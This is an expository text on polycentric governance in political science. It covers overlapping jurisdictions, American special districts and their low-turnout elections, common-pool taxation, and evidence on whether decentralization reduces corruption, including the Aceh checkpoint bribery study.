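In the middle of the twentieth century, a typical American metropolitan area had dozens of separate towns, counties, school districts and water boards. Many reformers thought this was chaotic and wanted to merge them into a single government, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called "Gargantua". The three doubted that the existing arrangement was chaotic. They described it as polycentric, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making" that were formally independent of each other. These centres also formed a system to the extent that they took account of one another as competitors, made contracts and worked together, or used a central body to settle disputes, which researchers would have to establish case by case.

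In *Polycentricity*, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom (1972) restated the conditions under which a polycentric system could be efficient. The size of each government has to match the area its services affect, governments have to cooperate where they would all gain, and they need a way to resolve conflicts. He also admitted that the 1961 paper, which he had written with two others, had seriously neglected the general rules that Polanyi had emphasized. For example, if a town pays the county to test evidence from crime scenes and no court can enforce the contract, having two independent governments only gives the county a chance to keep the money without doing the tests.

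### Federations, anarchies and polycentric systems

Aligica and Tarko identify three basic features of a polycentric system:

- there are many centres of decision;
- a single set of overarching rules, whether legal or cultural, applies to them all;
- order emerges from competition between the centres' different ideas and methods, without anyone having planned it as a whole.

They then compare several likely examples, including science, markets, the common law and constitutional democracy, and look for conditions that all of them meet. At least one centre must be able to put a different idea into practice, not merely propose it. Centres at lower levels must make their own operational decisions. The people subject to the rules must find them useful enough to have reason to keep them, which is close to what earlier sections called self-enforcing.

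These conditions separate polycentricity from several arrangements that also have many centres:

| Arrangement | Who can overrule a regional or local body? | How do the bodies' territories fit together? | Do shared rules hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized unitary state | The centre, on anything | Usually one inside another | Yes |
| Neatly nested federation | Nobody, where the constitution guarantees the body's powers | One inside another | Yes |
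| Polycentric system | No single authority on every subject | They often overlap | Yes |
| Violent anarchy | Whoever is stronger | The bodies fight over them | No |

A polycentric system can exist without a state. Aligica and Tarko count peaceful forms of anarchy as polycentric, because people in them follow common rules even though nobody has a monopoly on force.

Polycentricity is harder to distinguish from federalism. Vincent Ostrom considered the United States polycentric because its constitution divides power both between governments and within them. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, argues that a federation whose parts all fit neatly inside one another under a single source of authority is fragmented but not fully polycentric. By Riker's definition, a country with a single source of authority would not be a federation, since its units would have no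 guaranteed powers. McGinnis mainly adds overlap and variety, counting school districts, river agreements that cross state lines, professional associations, charities and churches as well as the nation and the states.

### How overlap could limit abuse

Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever has the final power to make and enforce laws must be above them. Rousseau saw a similar difficulty, comparing a government that promises to obey a constitution to a person who makes a contract with himself. Vincent Ostrom thought both were right about a state with one ultimate authority, and that the solution is to have no such authority. If several sets of officials can each block the others, one can enforce the constitution against another. He added that this also requires independent courts, rights that individuals can assert there, and citizens willing to break a law they believe unconstitutional and accept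 the punishment if they lose in court.

Ferguson, a suburb of St. Louis, Missouri, with about 21,000 residents, shows how this can work, though slowly. In 2015 the US Justice Department reported that city officials had pushed the police and the municipal court to raise money from fines. The city expected fines and fees to bring in about $3.1 million of its $13.3 million in general revenue that year, and Black residents bore most of the burden. Complaining to the city was of little use, because the city was collecting the money. But residents also lived under state and federal governments, neither of which depended on Ferguson's fines. In 2016 the city agreed to reforms supervised by a federal court.

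Separate governments also limited the reach of Ferguson's officials, who had no power over drivers who stayed out of the city. A single police force for the whole area could have imposed the same policy on everyone. But this protection is only partial, because separate governments contain an abuse only if they do not all have the same reason to commit it. A number of St. Louis County's approximately 90 municipalities also relied heavily on fines because they had similarly weak tax bases.

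The large number of municipalities did make comparison easier, much as voters in Besley and Case's account judge their governor by the taxes in neighbouring states. Campaigners published figures showing how much of each town's revenue came from its court, and in 2015 the state legislature lowered the share that could come from traffic fines.

Vincent Ostrom's main example is the political boss. He draws on the political writer Moisei Ostrogorski, who observed that in constituencies of more than 100,000 people, the cost of campaigning favours those who make a business of it. A boss who decides which candidates run can then give them orders once they are in office. Courts, councils and mayors remain formally independent but all answer to him. In the late nineteenth century, bosses built such machines in several American cities and states, but none ever controlled the whole country. Ostrom concedes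 that there was a great deal of corruption, but argues that reform remained possible because even the most successful boss could not control decisions made elsewhere.

The one-party South is a harder case for him. Its rulers never controlled the national government either, but for decades that government was unwilling to act against them.

### What the police studies found

In the 1970s the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent and later shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, began testing the reformers' claim that bigger police departments serve people better. Her group started in Indianapolis, where they compared neighbourhoods with their own small police departments to very similar adjacent neighbourhoods served by the much larger city force. They then carried out studies in Chicago and St. Louis, and others repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Ostrom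 and Whitaker's Chicago study, *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, examined policing in Black neighbourhoods and whether smaller governments might make officials there more responsive.

The group found no case in which a large centralized department did better across the group's measures than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. According to Aligica and Tarko, it also checked its results against a survey of residents of 109 cities with populations over 10,000.

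Comparing similar neighbourhoods on either side of a boundary is a good way to rule out differences in wealth or housing as explanations. It cannot rule out the possibility that some people moved to an independent suburb because they already liked how it was run.

The group next studied how policing worked across whole metropolitan areas. *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), by Elinor Ostrom, Roger Parks and Gordon Whitaker, covers 1,454 agencies in 80 areas, which had between 2 and 91 agencies each. According to the archived data, Ostrom's *Decision-Related Research on the Organization of Service Delivery Systems in Metropolitan Areas* (1984), the group chose the 80 areas at random from 200, all with fewer than 1.5 million people and each within a single state, so the results may not apply to the largest cities.

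Agencies seldom duplicated each other's work or refused to cooperate, though reformers had expected to find both. Agencies that patrolled the same area usually divided it by time of day, type of road or the kind of people they served. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries. Small departments also put a larger share of their officers on the street. At ten in the evening, the typical municipal department with 5 to 10 officers had one officer on patrol for fewer than 2,400 residents, compared with one for more than 4,200 in departments with more than 150 officers.

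Elinor Ostrom and her co-authors warned that this did not show that small departments protected people better, because nobody had yet established what the extra patrols achieved. Small departments also relied on others for services such as training, laboratory tests and places to hold suspects. The studies therefore support a mixture of large and small departments more than small ones alone. Aligica and Tarko report that areas with such a mixture generally did better than those with only one or two large departments.

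People took the group's findings as support for community policing, in which officers work closely with local residents, and many American police departments adopted it. According to *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016), later research suggests that it has generally been ineffective and often hard to sustain. The article attributes this to strategic interaction among federal, state and local agencies. If that is right, overlap may weaken local control, for instance when a police chief gives more attention to a federal agency that offers money than to residents.

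Good police services also don't rule out abuse. St. Louis was one of the places where small departments compared well in the 1970s, and Ferguson is one of its suburbs. A department can answer calls promptly and still fine people for trivial offences to raise money for the city.

### Irrigation in Nepal and nested enterprises

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues also studied resources that many people share and can use up, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. In Nepal, farmers built and run many irrigation systems, while government agencies run others. The political scientist Wai Fung Lam compared the two kinds on the condition of the canals, how much water reached the farmers at the far end, and how much the land produced. After he allowed for differences in the environment, the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three. Later work with an expanded set of 229 systems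 confirmed this result.

The supply of water at the far end is most relevant to the abuse of power, because farmers near the source can take more than their share and those downstream can do little about it on their own. Where farmers ran the system, they met to agree on rules, appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers. The evidence is observational, and agencies may have taken on places that were harder to irrigate in ways Lam could not measure. It also compares local control with control by a distant agency, which is not quite the same as comparing many overlapping centres with one.

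An experiment in Colombia avoids the first problem, though on a small scale. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues had villagers who depended on local resources play a game in which they chose how long to spend harvesting from a forest. Everyone did best if they all held back, but each could gain by taking more. After ten rounds, people in five villages could talk to one another before making their decisions. In another five, the researchers announced a limit, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding it. The villagers who could talk took less than those given a limit. The low inspection rate was realistic for poor rural areas, but a well-enforced limit might have produced a different result.

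In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared shared resources that people had managed successfully for generations with others whose management had failed. She found no particular rules that worked everywhere, so she looked for general features, which she called design principles. They include clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small, cheap ways of settling disputes, and a government that recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.

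Her eighth principle, nested enterprises, is the most relevant to polycentricity. If a resource is part of a larger system, people need to organize at several levels. In one of her cases, nine irrigation associations in the Philippines each looked after their own canals but jointly maintained a brush dam that floods regularly destroyed. No single association could have rebuilt the dam fast enough, but the federation did not need to decide how to divide water among individual fields. A later review of roughly a hundred studies found that about two thirds supported the principles as a whole.

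Most of the evidence for polycentric governance, like the irrigators' case, concerns public services and shared resources. Very little of it concerns tyranny. The irrigators succeeded partly because the national government left them alone, which people cannot count on when a would-be autocrat is in power.

### Who can use so many centres

McGinnis, a former director of the research workshop that the Ostroms founded, is sympathetic to polycentric governance but describes six ways in which it typically goes wrong. The most serious for the abuse of power is that some groups organize much more easily than others, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965. If weaker pollution rules saved ten firms a million dollars each and cost a million residents 20 dollars each, the residents would lose twice as much as the firms gained. But each firm could afford a lobbyist, while hardly any resident would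 spend a day at a public hearing to save 20 dollars. If five agencies shared responsibility for pollution, the firms could lobby all five.

Vincent Ostrom recognized that public bodies might also collude to "raid the public treasury". He answered that the people they harmed could seek help from other officials, and that giving one body a monopoly would make such help harder to find. This is persuasive when the victims know what is happening and have the means to complain. McGinnis accepts that they often lack the means, and that well-organized groups may use public authority to push their costs onto others. He thinks a polycentric system can last only if governments make it a priority to help groups of all kinds organize. But this requires the people in power to help their potential opponents.

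Overlap also blurs responsibility. If a river is dirty and a city, a county, a state agency and a river commission all have some power over it, voters may not know whom to remove. This is a worse version of the problem Bednar described, in which voters reward or punish politicians for results without knowing who produced them. McGinnis admits that this makes it harder to remove bad officials, and that organizing anything takes more time and effort. He reports that scholars in the Ostroms' tradition expect better services to make up for these drawbacks more often than people would think. That expectation does not address whether an official who takes bribes is more likely to be caught.

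Failures of coordination are so common that McGinnis calls them a possible "Achilles' heel" of polycentric governance. His example is American health care, which has grown out of many separate public and private programmes. Some duplicate each other, while some needs go unmet. Each programme also creates a group that benefits from it and may resist wider reform. Such a system is difficult to transform quickly because many bodies can block a change. This hinders anyone trying to seize power, but it also protects well-established abuses.

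McGinnis replies that problems in one part of a system can often be corrected from another. In the United States, some states once attracted factories by allowing them to pollute. National law then set a minimum standard, campaigners publicized which companies polluted most, and some companies began competing to look greener. He presents this as a success for polycentric governance, and many independent groups did contribute to it. But national law set a minimum that the states had found hard to set themselves while they were competing for factories. The example suggests that polycentric governance works best when one centre is strong enough to set limits for the rest.

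Aligica and Tarko also suggest that a polycentric system is more likely to break down into rule by one authority or into violence if outsiders write the rules, leaving is difficult, information is secret, majorities decide, or each centre's power is tied to a territory. They base this list mainly on reasoning about which arrangements are closest to failure, rather than on counts of actual breakdowns. Ordinary federations have at least two of these weaknesses, since their units are territorial and generally use majority rule.

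### Whether the theory can fail

These claims are hard to test without an agreed definition. Aligica and Tarko list five features of polycentric systems that can each take two forms and two that can each take three, which gives 2⁵ × 3² = 288 possible types. Some of these may have no real examples, but the theory is unlikely to yield the same prediction for a scientific community, a wholesale market and the government of Chicago, all of which it covers.

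A bigger problem is that some definitions make success a condition of being polycentric. Aligica and Tarko's definition requires that people in a system have good reasons to follow its rules, and they classify many-centred systems without this feature as having degenerated into violent anarchy. The water-governance researchers Claudia Pahl-Wostl and Christian Knieper include effective coordination in their definition. If a system stops being polycentric as soon as its members stop cooperating, then no failure of cooperation can count as evidence against polycentricity.

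McGinnis tries to solve this by separating a system's structure and processes from its results. He calls a system "proto-polycentric" if it has many overlapping authorities that adjust to one another, whether or not they produce good results. A researcher could then identify such systems in advance and check whether their officials abuse power less. But McGinnis also recommends treating real systems' shortcomings as signs of "missing institutions", much as economists blame some market failures on missing markets. This may help reformers, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter could explain almost any abuse by saying that the system needed one more centre.

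## General-purpose governments and single-task bodies

A Swiss canton and an American mosquito-control district can both make their own decisions, but only the canton could do much to resist a national government. Hooghe and Marks (2003), in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, divide such bodies into two types. A general-purpose jurisdiction, or Type I, is a lasting territorial government with many functions. A task-specific jurisdiction, or Type II, typically has one function and may overlap with other jurisdictions.

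| | General-purpose (Type I) | Task-specific (Type II) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Many, bundled together | Usually one |
| Overlap of membership | None between jurisdictions at the same level | Common |
| Number of levels | A few, such as local, regional and national | No limit, since each body covers whatever area suits its task |
| Durability | Usually several decades or more | Meant to change or close as needs change |

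The canton of Zurich is clearly Type I. It has its own taxes, police and courts, its residents belong to no other canton, and it has been part of Switzerland since 1351. The international commission for the Rhine is Type II, because it deals only with the river and its member countries belong to many other organizations. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is also Type II, because anyone may take part and it closes its working groups when they finish. An American school district is mostly Type II because it has a single task, but it resembles Type I in that its borders can last for generations and most homes are in only one district.

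The United Nations fits neither type well. Its General Assembly discusses almost any subject, as a general-purpose government would, but it can't tax or police anyone. Zürn (2020), in *Unravelling multi-level governance systems*, adds that the UN has little ability to coordinate specialized organizations, such as those for health and food. He objects to treating the two types as alternatives, because every established Western democracy contains hundreds of task-specific bodies alongside its general-purpose ones.

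### Two ways to limit the cost of coordination

A shopping centre in one town can bring traffic to the next. Hooghe and Marks regard the work of settling such matters as the main drawback of dividing authority, and they cite the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's claim that this work grows exponentially with the number of parties. The claim is plausible because if five bodies can each accept or reject a plan, there are 32 possible combinations of answers, and with twenty bodies there are more than a million.

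General-purpose governments limit this problem by keeping the number of negotiators small. A council that runs roads, schools and housing can settle conflicts between them at one meeting, and can offer a neighbourhood a new school in return for accepting a road. The levels also differ greatly in size, so a country needs only a few. In Hooghe and Marks's figures, a typical American state had 3.76 million people, a typical county 69,600, and a typical town or township 8,800. A single system of courts usually settles disputes between the levels.

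Task-specific bodies can be far more numerous if their tasks hardly affect one another. Hooghe and Marks take this idea from the social scientist Herbert Simon, who argued that an organization should put activities that constantly affect one another in the same unit and separate those that rarely do. A library board and a cemetery board, for example, have little need to coordinate, while a housing authority and a school district have much more, because new homes bring new pupils. Hooghe and Marks (2020), in *A postfunctionalist theory of multilevel governance*, concede that splitting off tasks is only a partial remedy, since even well-designed jurisdictions affect their neighbours.

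Public transport around San Francisco illustrated both the difficulty of coordinating separate bodies and a possible answer. In the late 1970s, seven overlapping jurisdictions were involved in it, and passengers changing from a bus to a train needed the timetables to match. The political scientist Donald Chisholm concluded that the arrangement worked well, thanks to both formal institutions and informal networks. But one of the seven was a regional commission that reviewed budgets and coordinated long-term plans, so the other six were not coordinating entirely on their own.

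Decisions can also be hard to make within a single body. Clarke and Hansmann (2025), in *Special-Purpose Governments*, argue that this explains why American governments tend to provide either one service or many. Farmers who get only irrigation water from a district want roughly the same things from it. If the district also ran a hospital, they would have more to disagree about. A government serving people with varied interests works better when it provides a wide range of services.

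### Resisting a centre

A state governor who defies a president can draw on taxes, police and voters. If the national government withholds money for roads, the governor can move some from another part of the budget. General-purpose governments often have people's loyalty too. Hooghe and Marks observe that many rest on a shared identity, and that the strongest demands for regional power have come from national minorities. A Catalan government can bring crowds into the streets to defend its powers more easily than a single-task body such as a sewer board could.

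The same combination of powers makes a general-purpose government more dangerous to its own residents. In the one-party South, allied officials controlled voter registration, the police, the courts and the schools. A Black teacher who tried to register to vote could lose her job and get no help from the sheriff or the local judge. A water district can overcharge people or refuse to connect their homes, but it can't arrest them for complaining. How much this limits the harm depends on the task, since a body that only runs elections could do a great deal of damage.

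Giving each task to a separate body also protects people only if different people run them. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, Robert Moses, who never won an election, held as many as twelve public posts at once in New York. He ran parks, highways and bridges, and his projects forced many thousands of people from their homes. His Triborough Bridge Authority had its own income from tolls, which it pledged to bondholders in contracts that politicians could not easily change. In 1934 the Roosevelt administration tried to force him off its board by threatening to withhold federal money, but backed down after a public outcry. A single-task body with enough money and a popular leader can evidently resist a central government, though Moses's money and popularity also made it hard for elected officials to control him.

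Most single-task bodies are much easier to override. In 1967 Florida created an unusually broad special district for Walt Disney's planned resort and gave votes to landowners, so the company in effect chose the board. In 2023, after Disney criticized a state law on teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity, the legislature gave the governor the power to appoint the board. Florida could also have withdrawn powers from a city, but replacing an elected city council would have taken the vote away from far more people.

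### The governments few people notice

The United States has more task-specific governments than general-purpose ones. The 2022 Census of Governments, the latest full one, counted 39,555 special districts and 12,546 independent school districts, compared with 38,736 counties, municipalities and townships. By 2025 there were 40,199 special districts, according to Silva and Wintemute's *Government Organization Summary Report* (2026). The new districts were mainly in Colorado, Florida, Nebraska and Texas. They generally provided two or more services, which fits Clarke and Hansmann's account less well. Fire protection is the most common task in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Special district governments by function*.

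Clarke and Hansmann calculate that special districts' revenue, after inflation, grew by 1,815 per cent between 1957 and 2017, while federal revenue grew by 371 per cent. District revenue started from a low base, but by 2017 it had reached 249 billion dollars, more than a third of what municipalities received.

Many residents would struggle to name the districts they pay for. In *Special Districts* (2021), Goodman describes asking homeowners in his public administration classes to read their property tax bills line by line. They recognize the county, the city and the schools, but the bills also list bodies such as mosquito abatement districts and joint water authorities. *Imperfect Union* (2009), by the political scientist Christopher Berry, counts 70 local officials who represent a resident of Cook County, Illinois. Voting for all of them would mean going to the polls on six dates over four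 years.

Few people vote in local elections. Berry (2024) reports typical turnout of 20 per cent for mayors and an average of 8 per cent for school boards in Michigan. In special districts in Nassau County, New York, turnout was often below 5 per cent, although it was 44 per cent in the same precincts for the governor's election that year. Nassau's local elections took place on 24 different dates, none of them the day of the main November election. *The Timing of Elections* (Berry and Gersen, 2010) reports that turnout in four of the county's sanitation districts was as low as 3 per cent in 2002.

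Low turnout matters most when the people who vote have interests that most eligible voters don't share, a pattern Berry and Gersen call selective participation. Suppose a district has 10,000 eligible voters, of whom 300 are its employees and their relatives, and all 300 always vote. At 44 per cent turnout, they cast about 7 per cent of the votes. At 5 per cent, they cast 60 per cent and can legally and openly choose the board that sets the employees' pay.

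School districts provide some evidence of the effect. Teachers are about seven times as likely as ordinary voters to vote in school district elections, according to research that Berry cites. The Monkey Cage's *Special interests and off year elections* (2011) summarizes a study by the political scientist Sarah Anzia, which found that districts voting separately from major elections paid experienced teachers over 3 per cent more than other districts. This suggests that organized groups gain from elections that most people ignore, although the difference is modest and higher pay may help a district keep good teachers.

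In some districts the law excludes most residents from voting. The Supreme Court normally requires local governments to give each person an equal vote, but in 1981 it exempted an Arizona district that supplied water and sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people. Only landowners could vote, and those with more land had more votes. Clarke and Hansmann note that the Court described such districts as "essentially business enterprises". That description fits a small irrigation scheme better than a utility serving much of Phoenix.

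Holding local elections on the same day as national ones is a fairly simple remedy for some of these problems. Berry reports that it roughly doubles turnout and makes voters more representative, especially in age. However, it doesn't make them better informed about subjects such as mosquito control, and they may leave the lower part of a long ballot blank.

### Taxes that pile up

Districts that share taxpayers may together tax them too much, even if each district's own voters are satisfied. Suppose a town has ten single-task districts, each used by a different tenth of its 10,000 residents. Each district considers a project that costs every resident 10 dollars and is worth 50 dollars to each of its 1,000 users. Those users gain 40 dollars each, so they vote for it, and few others turn out. If all ten projects pass, every resident pays 100 dollars and receives something worth 50. A single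 council answering to all residents would have more reason to reject all ten.

Economists call this a common-pool problem, because the districts draw on the same tax base as fishing boats draw on the same stock of fish. Berry (2008), in *Piling On*, looked for this problem in 2,910 American counties. He divided the number of taxing districts in each county by its number of municipalities to measure how many layers of government a typical resident paid for. He then compared the revenue local governments raised per person, controlling for income, age, education, population and other characteristics.

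Counties with four overlapping taxing bodies per municipality raised $137 to $402 more per person than those with one, depending on the method. That is roughly 10 to 25 per cent of the median of $1,486.

People who want more public spending might create more districts, rather than the districts causing the spending. To address this, Berry predicted the amount of overlap in 2002 from its level in 1972, and separately from state laws on forming local governments. Overlap was still associated with higher revenue under both methods. A recent wish to spend is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the same pattern could still appear if residents of some counties have favoured high spending since the 1960s.

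Berry also tested several other explanations. Counties with more overlap did not generally provide more kinds of service, and their extra spending was not just on construction. The effect was also no larger in states that strictly limited municipal taxes, as it should have been if officials were creating districts mainly to get around those limits. When he counted only the extra spending on services that nearly every county provides, the effect was about 5 to 15 per cent of locally raised revenue.

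These results complicate Brennan and Buchanan's argument for dividing the power to tax among competing governments. Districts covering the same house can't compete for the family living in it, because the family must accept all of them or move away from all of them. If one district's high taxes drive people out, that district bears only part of the loss.

Higher taxes are not necessarily an abuse. Berry notes that if competition between towns keeps taxes too low, overlapping districts may bring taxes closer to the level residents need. The extra money may also pay for better services. His results show that dividing government by task is associated with higher taxes, but they don't show how much of the difference is rent.

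Political parties may provide the coordination that separate districts lack. In *Imperfect Union*, Berry found that counties with strong party organizations largely avoided the common-pool problem. A party that wants to win the county has a reason to stop its members on the library board from annoying taxpayers. But this puts nominally separate bodies under one organization, much as the political bosses did.

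### Letting members leave

The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger want task-specific governments that people can leave without moving house, which they call functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions (FOCJ). Each would perform one function over whatever area suited it, and the areas could overlap. Citizens and municipalities could join or leave, and a jurisdiction that lost too many of them would close. For example, a village unhappy with its school association could join the one in the next valley. Frey argues in *A Utopia?* that a government does not need a monopoly over a territory.

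The proposal builds on existing Swiss practice. Hooghe and Marks report Frey and Eichenberger's estimate that Switzerland has about 5,000 communes with special tasks, such as schooling or street lighting. The canton of Zurich alone had 178 associations of municipalities in 1994, running services such as hospitals and rubbish collection. These figures suggest that a stable, well-governed country can have many single-task bodies. The Swiss example is much weaker evidence for competition between them, because their membership rules vary and a household can't always choose another supplier.

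Berry warns that giving overlapping local governments more power to tax, as Frey recommends, may create a new common-pool problem. This objection is weaker where members can leave easily. Berry's evidence comes from American districts, which can compel everyone in their territory to belong. If a household could leave an expensive library district and stop paying its tax, the district would have much more reason to control its spending.

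Easy exit creates a different problem. Suppose a school association taxes 100 households at 5 per cent of their income. Ninety earn 50,000 dollars each and ten earn 500,000. If the ten richest leave to form their own association, the original one loses about 53 per cent of its revenue but perhaps only a tenth of its pupils. Clarke and Hansmann describe a similar complaint that American special districts make local redistribution harder by letting small groups separate their services from everyone else's. A higher government could require every household to belong to a school association and redistribute money between associations, but it would need considerable power over them.

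Some services, such as flood defences, protect households even after they stop paying. Membership of the bodies that provide these services therefore has to be compulsory, so members can no longer threaten to leave.

Critics also doubt that voters can hold so many bodies to account. Trein, in *Multi-level Governance*, describes a wider concern that when several levels of government negotiate policy, decision-makers may not answer to the people affected. *Future European Alliance* (2018), which proposes FOCJ for Europe, says new institutions must be democratic and have strong support from citizens. But if every jurisdiction held its own elections, turnout might be as low as in Nassau County. Exit could make up for low turnout only if people noticed they were paying too much.

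## Does decentralization reduce corruption?

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, argued that the level of bribery depends heavily on how government is organized, and that it is very high where a weak government does not control its own agencies. Their theory treats a bribe as a price. Dividing authority among more officials may raise this price if a business needs permits from all of them, or lower it if the business can get the same permit from any one of them.

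### How two officials can charge more than one

Suppose twelve people would open shops in a town if there were no bribes, but only 12 − P do when each has to pay a total bribe of P. If a single official controls permission, he collects P(12 − P), which is largest when P is 6. Six shops then open, and he makes 36.

Now suppose each shop needs a building permit from the city and a trading licence from the province, and a different official sells each. If the provincial official charges 4, a city official who charges p collects p(8 − p), which is highest when p is also 4. The total bribe rises to 8, only four shops open, and the two officials make 32 between them. If both charged 3, each would make 18 instead of 16. But if one charges 3, the other can make 20.25 by charging 4.5, so the lower bribes won't last without a boss or a reliable agreement.

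| Who sells permission | Each bribe | Total bribe per shop | Shops opened | Officials' total takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Two officials, both permits required | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Five officials, all permits required | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Two officials selling the same permit | Near 0 | Near 0 | Nearly 12 | Near 0 |

The last row shows the opposite case, in which a shopkeeper can go to either official. If one charges 6, the other can take all his customers by charging 5, so they undercut each other until the bribe is close to zero. Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, from a course at MIT, adds that if the officials compete by deciding how many permits to issue, the bribe still falls as the number of officials grows, but not to zero.

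Decentralization can help companies avoid corrupt officials, but it can also increase the number of officials in a position to demand bribes. A company that can move may avoid a corrupt official in Ohio by building its factory in Michigan. Once it has settled on Ohio, it may need approval from the city, county, state and federal governments, and approval from one can't replace approval from another.

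Cheaper bribes can do harm. When builders bribe inspectors to overlook missing fire escapes, competition between corrupt inspectors lowers the price, and more unsafe buildings go up.

### Truckers in Aceh

Bribes are usually hard to observe, but surveyors for Olken and Barron's *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009) recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants while riding along on 304 truck trips to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh. The surveyors did not stand out because drivers there usually travel with an assistant. At a checkpoint, the driver typically handed over about a dollar or a packet or two of cigarettes, and the officer hardly ever mentioned a violation. Illegal payments came to about $40 a trip, more than the driver and his assistant earned.

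Officers at checkpoints along a road are like officials who each issue a required permit, because a driver has to get past all of them. In August 2005 a peace agreement ended a thirty-year civil war in Aceh, and the government withdrew more than 31,000 police and soldiers from the province. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 30 to between two and three. About 12 checkpoints remained on the rest of the road, which runs through North Sumatra, where the withdrawal did not apply.

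Olken and Barron looked at what then happened to bribes in North Sumatra. If custom fixed the amounts, they should have stayed the same. A single boss controlling all the checkpoints would have wanted the same total from each truck as before, so each remaining bribe should have risen by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints. If each officer set his own price, the bribes should have risen by less, and drivers should have paid less overall.

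The average bribe rose by 0.54 to 0.81 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints. At the lower figure, going from 42 checkpoints to 15 would make each remaining bribe about three quarters larger but still cut the driver's total payments by more than a third. This matches the theory of independent officials, although several of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a single boss. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when there are many checkpoints. In the shop example with twenty officials, each bribe would rise by 0.95 per cent for every 1 per cent fall in the number of officials.

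Officers at checkpoints near the end of a trip also took larger bribes than those near the start. Suppose a trip is worth $100 to the driver and each of two officers can take half of what he still stands to gain. The second officer will take $50, so the driver stands to gain only $50 when he bargains with the first, who takes $25. A business that applies for its permits one after another may likewise pay the largest bribe at the last office.

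Indonesia's police and army are national forces, so these officers were setting their own prices inside centralized hierarchies. The study is good evidence that independent bribe-takers together charge more than is in their own interest, but it is not evidence that federations have more independent bribe-takers than unitary states do.

### Spending shares and federal constitutions

The first systematic comparison of countries suggested that decentralization reduces corruption. In *Decentralization and Corruption* (2002), Fisman and Gatti measured the share of government spending made below the national level in 57 countries between 1980 and 1995. They compared it with a consultancy's ratings of how likely officials were to demand bribes, controlling for income, civil liberties and population.

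Countries that did more of their spending locally had better corruption ratings. A local share 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with a rating about 0.4 standard deviations better. The result held when Fisman and Gatti added other controls, such as trade and ethnic diversity. It was weaker and less reliable when they used an index based on how often German exporters said deals involved kickbacks.

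Clean government might also lead to decentralization, since corrupt national officials have a reason to keep control of the money. Fisman and Gatti tried to deal with this by using countries' legal traditions. Lower levels of government did 21 per cent of public spending in countries with British legal origins and 12 per cent in those with French ones. Corruption in the 1980s cannot have caused spending differences that come from much older legal traditions, so using only those differences should avoid the problem. When they did this, the estimated benefit of decentralization was about two thirds larger.

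The method works only if legal tradition affects corruption solely through local government spending, which is doubtful. In *The causes of corruption*, Treisman (2000) found that countries with a history of British rule had less perceived corruption, and these countries may differ from former French colonies in many other ways.

Treisman also found that federations had more perceived corruption than unitary states. In 2004, John Gerring and Strom Thacker likewise found that unitary and parliamentary governments were less corrupt. These findings do not necessarily contradict Fisman and Gatti's, because federations do not always spend more through local governments than unitary states do. Denmark, a unitary state, spends heavily through its local governments, while Malaysia, a federation, does not.

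Both results proved fragile. *Political decentralization and corruption* (Fan, Lin and Treisman, 2008) reports that when Treisman reviewed the research in 2007, the link between local spending and lower corruption weakened once he allowed for countries' religious traditions. The link between federalism and higher corruption disappeared as he added more countries. The Nordic countries may partly explain why the first link weakened. They are historically Protestant, they usually get excellent ratings for honesty, and their local governments are among the strongest in Europe, so a comparison that ignores religion may attribute their low corruption to local government when it has another cause.

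### What the ratings measure

Most of these studies relied on indexes of perceived corruption, which combine the opinions of business people, risk analysts and other experts. In 2000 the World Bank's index ranked Argentina and Macedonia close together, at 103rd and 114th of 185 countries. But in a United Nations survey in the late 1990s, Argentines were three and a half times as likely as Macedonians to report that an official had demanded or expected a bribe from them in the past year. In another survey, about 27 per cent of managers in both France and Brazil said that firms like theirs frequently had to pay bribes, although experts considered France one of the least corrupt countries.

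Fan and colleagues suspect that experts sometimes infer how corrupt a country is from what they believe causes corruption. Factors such as democracy, press freedom and oil wealth account for almost nine tenths of the variation in the perception indexes. Once researchers allow for income, the same factors are only weakly related to how often people report paying bribes. This is a serious problem for studies of decentralization, because experts who believe local government is cleaner may give decentralized countries better ratings. Researchers would then conclude that decentralization reduces corruption even if it does not.

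Asking people about their own experience avoids this circularity, but they may not answer truthfully. In Aceh, drivers interviewed after their trips reported paying more than twice as much in bribes as surveyors had seen on other trips around the same time. The drivers received a flat sum for expenses and kept what was left, so they had a reason to exaggerate the bribes to their bosses. A manager who fears getting into trouble has a reason to understate them.

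### What 9,000 firms reported

Fan and colleagues used the World Business Environment Survey, for which a World Bank team interviewed managers of more than 9,000 firms in 80 countries in 1999 and 2000. The interviewers asked how often firms in the manager's line of business had to make irregular payments "to get things done", wording the question so that managers could answer without implicating themselves. About 9 per cent said "always" and roughly a third said "never".

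The researchers combined these answers with new data on how each country organized its government, and accounted for firms' size, ownership and other characteristics. Because some data were missing, their main comparisons covered at most about 6,700 firms in 67 countries.

| Difference between countries | Chance that a firm "always" has to pay | Chance that it "never" has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| One more tier of government | 2.6 points higher | 6.7 points lower |
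| Lower governments' revenue higher by about 5 per cent of GDP | 3 points lower | 7.7 points higher |
| Federal constitution | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Elected local executives | No significant difference | No significant difference |

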